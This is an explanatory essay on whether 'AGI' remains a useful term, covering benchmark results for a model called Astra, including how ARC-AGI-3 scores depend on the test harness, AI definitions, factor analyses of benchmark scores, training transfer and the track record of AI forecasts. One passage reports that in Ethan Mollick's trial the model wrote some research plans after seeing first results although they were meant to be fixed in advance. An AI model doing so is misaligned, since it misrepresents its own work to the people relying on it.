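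OpenAI reports very uneven benchmark scores for Astra. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't on a common scale, and without human scores for comparison they can't show where Astra performs worse than people. But they do make it hard to generalise from its performance in mathematics to its performance in other work.

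The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof. Claims about what "AI" can now do may combine the best results of several systems, none of which can do everything claimed.

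### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small unfamiliar games, show how much a verdict can depend on the test set-up. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its chosen action, and determines how much of its earlier work it can use on the next turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A person playing this way would have to write down anything worth remembering after every turn. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long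 conversations so that the model can reuse what it has already worked out.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. With both settings enabled, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how long the model works before it acts.

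| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference to Astra's score in the Standard harness and almost no difference in the adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra does better with no effort than with a little. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scores 34 points higher with no effort in the adapter than with full effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

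Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage compares two different tests this way, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

The right number depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player remembers what he was thinking a moment ago. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* illustrates the general problem by asking when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, because people already had the brains and lacked only the surroundings, or never, because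 no single person locked in a room with a notepad could do it. People who disagree about whether a model is AGI may be answering this kind of question differently.

ARC Prize based its human baseline on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes players who failed, so the baseline is somewhat higher than a typical person's performance. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and says that Astra surpassed human efficiency here.

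ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that range. The games have fixed rules, a limited format and definite goals, whereas much of what people learn has none of these. A system that fails the test lacks something AGI requires, but a system that passes may still lack other things. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra still falls well short.

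Even so, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra a "meaningful step change", both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. This is the kind of progress that matters under Chollet's measure of intelligence.

### Which definitions AI has met

AI systems have already met the definitions that require only breadth. ChatGPT was already "Emerging AGI" on Morris and colleagues' grid, and it was general in the sense that led Toner to say the term stopped being useful in 2022. Sloan's claim is also true in this sense.

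On any ordinary reading, existing systems still don't meet the definitions based on economic output. Even for non-physical work, AI doesn't clearly have the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model newer than Astra, to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about projects before they went out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the model tried to run the business, partly because some infrastructure it relied on did not exist yet, and he suspects that a person would have to put in a few hours a week.

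Mollick used a much weaker definition than OpenAI's: AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He judges that Fable "almost" meets it. In another trial, the model chose a research question, found data, and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. He thinks the paper is better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also wrote some of its plans after it had its first results, though it was supposed to fix them in advance. These flaws reflect poor judgement more than missing knowledge, so they are hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark.

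If a definition of AGI requires every human ability, it is easier to show that a system fails it than that a system meets it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, so one clear gap is enough to disqualify a system. The 100% score that Hendrycks and colleagues require works the same way, and GPT-5's lack of memory was enough to rule it out. Even if nobody could find a gap, some abilities would remain untested. The computer scientist Togelius (2025) argues that defining AGI as "an AI system that can do everything" is untestable, because we don't know how to define the space of all possible problems. He thinks AGI is unlikely ever to be a useful concept.

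Pennachin and Goertzel's definition is untestable for another reason. It requires a system to have its own worries and feelings, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a machine has any.

The common rough definition of AGI, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is the hardest to judge existing systems against. A system can match people on most tasks and still be terrible at the rest, and the result depends on which tasks are counted and whether the comparison is with average adults or experts. Astra and Fable 5.2 plausibly meet the definition if the tasks are short ones done at a computer and the comparison is with average adults, but they probably don't if the list gives proper weight to learning over months, managing people and noticing one's own mistakes.

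### What "sensible" leaves out

AI met the weakest definitions of AGI years ago, so Irving's claim can be true only if he excludes them as not sensible. There is a good reason to exclude them besides saving his claim. GPT-3 could already attempt a very wide range of tasks in 2020, but hardly anyone called it AGI, because it did most of them badly. People who used the term before ChatGPT generally meant human-level ability as well as breadth. Irving presumably did too. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded three weeks after his posts, he expected a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

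Irving's claim also predates Astra, so it should be judged by the systems of June 2026. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that in spring 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd gathered four of the most useful definitions and concluded that the AI of the time met none of them, because it was still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks. This supports Irving, though Todd's conclusion may depend on which definitions he counted as "useful", much as Irving's depends on which he counted as "sensible".

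The word matters most for definitions that require only average human ability at most cognitive tasks. These definitions aren't eccentric, since Toner's list includes one from Google DeepMind that requires little more. Anyone defending Irving's claim after Astra has to either read "cognitive tasks" broadly enough to include what the system can't do or require more than average ability. Either choice may be right, but if defenders make it only after seeing the latest results, no system could ever refute the claim. The claim is informative about AI only if they fix the list of sensible definitions first and stick to it.

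Sloan's thought experiment suggests that the list has changed, since a 2026 model would have astonished researchers in 2020. But their first reaction might not be reliable, because they would have seen the model pass professional exams and write working programs without yet knowing how uneven AI's abilities can be. After a few weeks of trying to hand their own jobs over to it, some of them might have stopped calling it AGI.

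Irving's claim was therefore defensible in June 2026 for definitions that require human-level ability across a broad range of work with little supervision. By the autumn it was doubtful for the least demanding of these, but it still held for the definition in OpenAI's charter and for stricter ones. Toner is right about the range of definitions as a whole. Irving's argument about the speed of progress doesn't depend on which of them is right, since both accept that AI has become much more general.

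## Generality as a cause of fast progress

Irving keeps the term "AGI" because he thinks generality helps explain why AI has advanced so fast. For that to be right, generality must have caused some of the speed, not just increased while AI was advancing.

### How breadth could speed up progress

Developers train a single model on text from nearly every field, so a better training method improves it at many kinds of work at once, including some that nobody had in mind. Programmers, lawyers and students all use the same model and share its costs, and the prospect of so many customers attracts investment in a larger one.

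Suppose a new training method costs $50 million to develop and is worth $1 million for each kind of work it improves. A company that sells only legal software wouldn't pay for it, but a company whose model does 100 kinds of work would get $100 million back.

This explanation makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that when training improves a model at one task, it also improves the model at others. The second is that revenue from a model with many uses can fund much more development than revenue from a model with one use.

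*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes two possible worlds that differ over the claim about learning. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models are good at many things only because customers want this and developers do the work. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. But early language models, which had only learned to predict loosely filtered web text, overtook specialised systems at one language task after another.

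Benchmark scores rise together in both worlds, but performance on tasks nobody worked on improves only in the deep world. A developer who concentrates on programming also gets a better all-round model in the deep world, but in the contingent world the model gets better mainly at programming.

### The factor model

Psychologists have a way of testing whether one ability could account for many scores. It goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, or g. Applied to AI, a simple version of his model is:

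s_ij = a_j + λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here s_ij is model i's score on test j, and a_j is the average score on that test. The general ability of model i is g_i, which is the same for every test. The loading, λ_j, is how many points the score on test j rises when g rises by one. The remainder, e_ij, covers luck and any strength or weakness specific to the model on that test.

Take three invented models and three tests:

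| | Maths | Coding | Law | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31 | 43 | 61 | −1 |
| Model B | 48 | 64 | 68 | 0 |
| Model C | 71 | 73 | 81 | 1 |
| Average (a) | 50 | 60 | 70 | |
| Loading (λ) | 20 | 15 | 10 | |

For model A in law, the formula gives 70 + 10 × (−1) = 60, one point below its real score. For model B in coding, it also gives 60, but B scored 64, so B is somewhat better at coding than its general ability suggests. To see how much g explains overall, we square the distance of each of the nine scores from its test's average and add up the squares, which gives 1,486. Of this total, 1,450 comes from g, so the share of variance explained by g is 98%.

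Researchers also check that all the tests correlate positively with each other, because the share can be high even when they don't. If models A and C swapped their law scores, for example, one number would still fit the table nearly as well, but the loading for law would be negative, and the models that were best at maths would be worst at law.

### What the studies found

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they sampled 29 models and the three factors were correlated with one another. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models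 and reported that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. A single factor didn't fit their data well, so they added a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

More recent studies also tend to find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. For the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, the first component explained 90%. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

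Epoch AI's own analysis of this kind gives only about half, compared with Krakauer's 90%, most likely because the two use different tests. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science questions, short programs and two kinds of mathematics, all of which a model can answer in text. Epoch AI's data include operating a computer, understanding video and running a simulated factory. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people. No such set exists for AI. Another mathematics test would probably raise Krakauer's 90%, and a test of folding laundry would lower it, so the percentage is a poor measure of how general AI is.

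Correlations between pairs of tests are a little easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank them identically, and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Such a small gap is surprising if coding and mathematics require largely different skills, although it could also arise because developers work on both.

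### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on 41 benchmarks. The main difficulty is that few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and old models would score zero on new ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, on the same scale, along with a slope α for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. The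 expression inside σ has the same form as the factor model, with C as the general ability and α as the loading.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built an earlier measure in 2024, they assumed a relationship between performance and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Ho and colleagues assume nothing about compute or dates, but their single number still predicts individual scores quite well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

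By this measure, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress also seems to have nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That finding is uncertain, because the same method detects an acceleration, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that contains none. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. One new way of training and running models seems to have raised scores on many different benchmarks, which fits Irving's explanation. But the estimated acceleration came several months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be the whole cause.

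Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ. Going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, and equal steps on the index needn't be equal increases in capability either. The index is therefore better evidence that abilities have risen together than of exactly how fast they have risen.

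Adding people to the scale causes another problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried this and found that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single difficulty rating suits both. It therefore uses four kinds of skill instead of one. A general factor that ranks models well against each other may be a poor guide to how close they are to human ability, which most definitions of AGI depend on.

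### Similar growth from different starting points

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. These estimates are based mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

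In 2025 METR compared this trend with trends in other domains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the result as similar exponential growth from different starting points. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, which is one form of jaggedness.

Suppose models can handle programming tasks that take a person an hour but, in some other domain, only tasks that take about a minute. The second horizon is about 60 times shorter, or roughly six doublings. Ho and colleagues' trend corresponds to a doubling about every five months. If both domains improve at that rate, the second stays about two and a half years behind the first. A general cause of progress can therefore improve AI quickly in every domain without making its abilities any less uneven.

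Computer use was one of the domains where AI lagged. *Where's my ten minute AGI* discusses OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People succeeded on about 73% of the tasks and the best AI systems at the time on a little over 40%, although METR's graph suggested that those systems could manage much longer software tasks. The systems were also much better than people at finding facts in very long documents. These scores are now old, but they show that a time horizon measured in one domain can be misleading about another.

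Evidence from ordinary jobs also suggests that models are improving across many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' ratings of how well models did job tasks. Newer models did better than older ones on the same tasks, and the improvement was similar across most families of jobs. This is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to programming and mathematics. It doesn't show whether the improvements had a single cause or whether developers worked on each kind of job.

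### Why scores might rise together anyway

Scores on different benchmarks might correlate only because of model size and training compute. Larger models do better at most things, and newer models are usually larger or trained for longer. Epoch AI warns that this alone will make benchmarks correlate when their results span many years. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way.

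Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only how far each model was above or below that line. The benchmarks still all correlated positively, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date also tends to be unusually good at the other tasks tested. Model size could still explain this, since two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, however, size explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor.

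The objection about compute also partly supports Irving's argument. Ho and colleagues looked at families of Llama models that share the same data and training method but differ in compute. On their central estimate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or around 70% of a year's progress at the frontier. A bigger training run raised many benchmark scores at once, without a separate project for each, which is close to the causal claim.

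It doesn't show that learning one subject helps with another. A library that doubles its budget can buy twice as many books on both law and chemistry, even though the law books don't help anyone learn chemistry. A larger model might likewise learn more about every subject in its broad data without its knowledge of one subject helping it learn the others.

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical pattern from the general factor as a cause, such as a single mental power that every test draws on. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without such a cause. If 100 small, unrelated skills vary equally between people, and every test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 skills. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 0.5, even though there is no general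 ability. Other theorists think that abilities start out separate and help each other to develop.

Irving's explanation could still hold even if Thomson's account is right about AI. If training on broad data gives a model thousands of small skills, and most tasks use many of them, then a better training method will still improve performance on most tasks together. The explanation requires overlapping skills and shared training, but not a single underlying ability.

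Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the four newest models. He connects the drop to reasoning models and the use of outside tools, and sees AI moving towards more varied abilities. He admits that four models are too few to confirm the trend. New models also score near the top of the older tests, so the drop may just reflect how little difference is left between them for a general factor to explain.

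He also reports that most of the correlations left after removing the general factor are negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath that factor. But the calculation produces negative correlations almost automatically, because the leftovers have to balance. In the small table above, B's extra four points in coding come with two fewer in both maths and law. With five tests that load about equally on the general factor, the average should be near −0.25 whatever the models' strengths are. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still correlate positively, as do school arithmetic and programming, which suggests two groups of skills below the general factor.

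### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Some critics deny that these statistics measure general intelligence. Togelius argues that psychologists' general intelligence is only the product of a factor analysis of tests they invented, and that different tests would yield a different measure. He also objects that the term "AGI" carries the unstated assumption that general intelligence is a single quantity.

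Togelius's claim about tests seems too strong when applied to people. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The claim is better supported for AI, because the share of variance that the general factor explains differs between sets of benchmarks, from about half in one to 90% in another. Togelius also points out that human abilities are a "motley bunch". People choose benchmarks that resemble work people do, so even perfectly correlated benchmarks would cover only a small part of what a mind could be good at.

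Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she says that a richer scientific account can better explain whatever the concept explained. In the abstract of a later talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help remove the concept from research and policy, and to ask instead which cluster of capabilities people and the planet need.

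This challenges Irving more directly than the complaint that AGI has no boundary, because he defends the term for what it explains. If "general intelligence" means a hidden quantity inside the model that produces its scores, Vallor's comparison is fair, since no study described here has found one. Irving's explanation doesn't need such a quantity, because we can observe breadth. One model does many tasks, and one developer improves them through the same training. An account based on clusters of capabilities would still have to explain why so many of them improved in the same few years. If developers had paid to improve each one separately, generality would explain much less.

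4gravitons agrees with Vallor about the science but thinks AGI makes sense as a product, as a word processor does. Processing words involves many abilities, some of which machines had before computers and some of which they still lack. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors transformed offices without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. The blog adds that many intellectual tasks seem to come bundled together. Employers and investors could respond to such a bundle whether or not it has any scientific unity. This defence supports the claim about money but doesn't settle the claim about learning.

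### Whether training on one thing improves another

Correlations compare different models, so to find out whether learning one thing helps with another, researchers have to change what they train a model on and test it on something else.

Computer code is the best-known case. Developers can add it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that adding code improved performance on most of the reasoning tasks it tested, most of which had nothing to do with programming. On these tasks, a model with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained partly on code did better than a 13-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists further studies that found benefits across model sizes and designs.

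But more code doesn't help with everything. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures of training data in which code made up 25%, 35% or 45%. In small models, more code went with somewhat better results on tests of social reasoning and much worse results on two tests of physical common sense, where the correlations were −0.94 and −0.77. The paper suggests that code lacks descriptions of the physical world. Code also displaces other text from the mixture, so some of the harm may come from the loss of that text.

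Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on mathematics, reported in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem and is rewarded for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case from a larger model. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks in each category. "Other reasoning" includes science, programming and planning, and "other tasks" includes conversation and following instructions.

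| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and imitation both greatly improved the model's mathematics, and also improved its other reasoning. On the remaining tasks, reinforcement learning helped, while imitation cut the average score by more than half. Huan and colleagues found the same difference among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains, and the exceptions had usually been trained by reinforcement learning. Training in one domain can therefore improve performance in others, but this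 depends heavily on the training method.

About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning benchmark, on which the model at first scored only 10.7%. Because that score was so low, part of the improvement might have come from learning how to present an answer. Without that benchmark, reinforcement learning still raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2.

Other reinforcement learning experiments support the same conclusion, with similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) found that models which learned to use a code interpreter only on mathematics problems could also use it well on other reasoning tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles raised scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8% even though the models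 remained poor at the games, which suggests that the gain did not come from skill at games. The models may instead have learned a useful habit, such as checking whether an answer meets all the conditions.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables unless trained on them directly. The paper's explanation is that pretraining had already taught the models a lot about the first group of subjects, and reinforcement learning drew that knowledge out. If so, much of the transfer during reinforcement learning depends on the breadth of pretraining. A model pretrained on data without any chemistry would gain little at chemistry from training on algebra. This fits Irving's explanation quite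 well, because it attributes later gains to broad data, but it also suggests that models will improve slowly at tasks that little has been written about.

The models with stated sizes in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and transfer in the largest systems could be stronger or weaker.

### Targeted training and shared costs

The strongest reason to doubt the deep world is what developers do with their money. Epoch AI notes that they are investing heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. If training on mathematics and code made a model good at accounting, there would be less reason to pay for accounting data as well. (There would still be some, since a developer can want more skill than transfer provides.)

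Targeted training also affects the scores. Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller one, on which models score higher if they are better at working independently on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Anthropic's focus on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The second component is borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world.

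A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for, and check whether scores on it rise with the general factor. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test, since its games were new and the best scores still rose steeply within six months. But once the test was public, companies could have trained on similar games.

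The claim about money could hold even in a fully contingent world. A developer would have to pay for each skill, but could still put them all into one model, train it on the same chips and sell it to every kind of customer. AlphaGo shows that AI can advance very quickly at one task without being general. Generality is more useful for explaining why AI advanced quickly at so many tasks in the same few years, and shared costs could account for much of this even if transfer were modest. The evidence supports Irving to this extent, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from breadth and how much from larger budgets that might have existed anyway.

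If most improvement comes from learning that transfers between tasks, a cheaper training method could keep raising many abilities even after spending levels off. If developers have to pay for improvements to most abilities separately, a fall in investment would slow progress almost everywhere, and progress would probably stall first on the tasks with the fewest paying customers.

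## Whether dropping the term would have spoiled forecasts

If breadth helped AI to advance quickly, people who expected breadth should have been less surprised by the speed. Irving makes a stronger claim about the term itself, that someone who stopped using "AGI" in 2022 would probably have mispredicted the rate of progress since then. Nobody can test this directly, but many people recorded forecasts around then, and enough of these have come due to allow a comparison.

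### Three ways to make the same forecast

Suppose three people in the summer of 2022 want to predict how well AI will do on a law exam a year later. A task-by-task forecaster looks at how quickly legal software has improved and how much money is going into it, and probably expects little change. A general-purpose forecaster notices that each new language model does better than the last at almost everything, and expects the next one to do better at law too, whether or not anyone trains it for law. An AGI forecaster thinks AI is on its way to matching people across most cognitive tasks, including law exams, so she also expects a much higher score.

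The AGI forecaster and the general-purpose forecaster disagree about almost nothing here. If both beat the task-by-task forecaster, thinking about generality helps, but that doesn't show that anyone needed the term "AGI". Irving's claim requires the AGI forecaster to beat the general-purpose forecaster as well.

Someone who gave up the term would also have quickly found a replacement. Toner notes, with some sarcasm, that when ChatGPT made "AGI" awkward, people kept the term and also coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

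"AGI" specifies a level of ability as well as breadth. The AGI forecaster expects progress to continue at least until AI matches people, while the general-purpose forecaster might expect it to stall at a useful but unreliable assistant. They would therefore disagree more about the next fifteen years than about next year's exam scores. Unfortunately, most of the forecasts that have come due are about exam scores a year or a few years ahead.

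### The forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level.

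Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reported that the forecasters did badly in the first year. They had predicted that AI would score 12.7% on MATH, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and it scored about 68%. They had thought both results extremely unlikely. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising what happens in short videos, but somewhat worse at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it. A forecaster who had expected faster progress on every task would have been wrong about the altered images.

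The 12.7% forecast for MATH missed by so much largely because of timing. The record was about 7% until the day the forecasts came due, when Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised it to 50.3%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast would have been too high.

People who had thought a lot about advanced AI also forecast the MATH score badly. The real score was even further outside the range published by Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, than outside the crowd's, and he called his prediction "quite poor" in a comment. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by then, a level AI reached in 2022.

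In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Both are close to the middle, where a good forecaster's results should often be. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. The Hypermind crowd was again far too low on MMLU. Its median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast, and he had warned that this looked wrong because, by his estimate, someone could get 74.2% just by combining two existing systems.

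Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had expected gains on MMLU to come from general improvements to language models, not from work aimed at the test. This was correct, since GPT-4 set the record without extra training for MMLU. On MATH he had expected more specialised work, and researchers did set that record by training GPT-4 further on mathematics.

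Steinhardt's MMLU forecast is probably the best-documented case in which reasoning from generality worked, but inferring "they will improve at MMLU" from "language models are improving at everything" doesn't require any view about AGI. A commenter under his first report recalls him arguing, at meetings some time before, that AGI was 80 years away. If the commenter remembers correctly, Steinhardt predicted benchmark scores well despite having earlier thought AGI was very remote.

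### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a much larger set of predictions in the year Irving names. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were either experts in AI or other fields, or superforecasters, generalists with strong records of predicting world events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

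By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
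| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters often grade probabilities like these with the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer. AI systems did reach gold level at the olympiad, so o is 1:

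Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

On this question, both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.001.

The square gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the real chance of an event is q and someone says p, the average score to expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. But a single score is mostly luck, because even an excellent forecaster will sometimes give 8.6% to something that then happens. One therefore averages Brier scores over many questions. (The other three AI questions asked for a number and not a yes or no, so they need a slightly different rule.)

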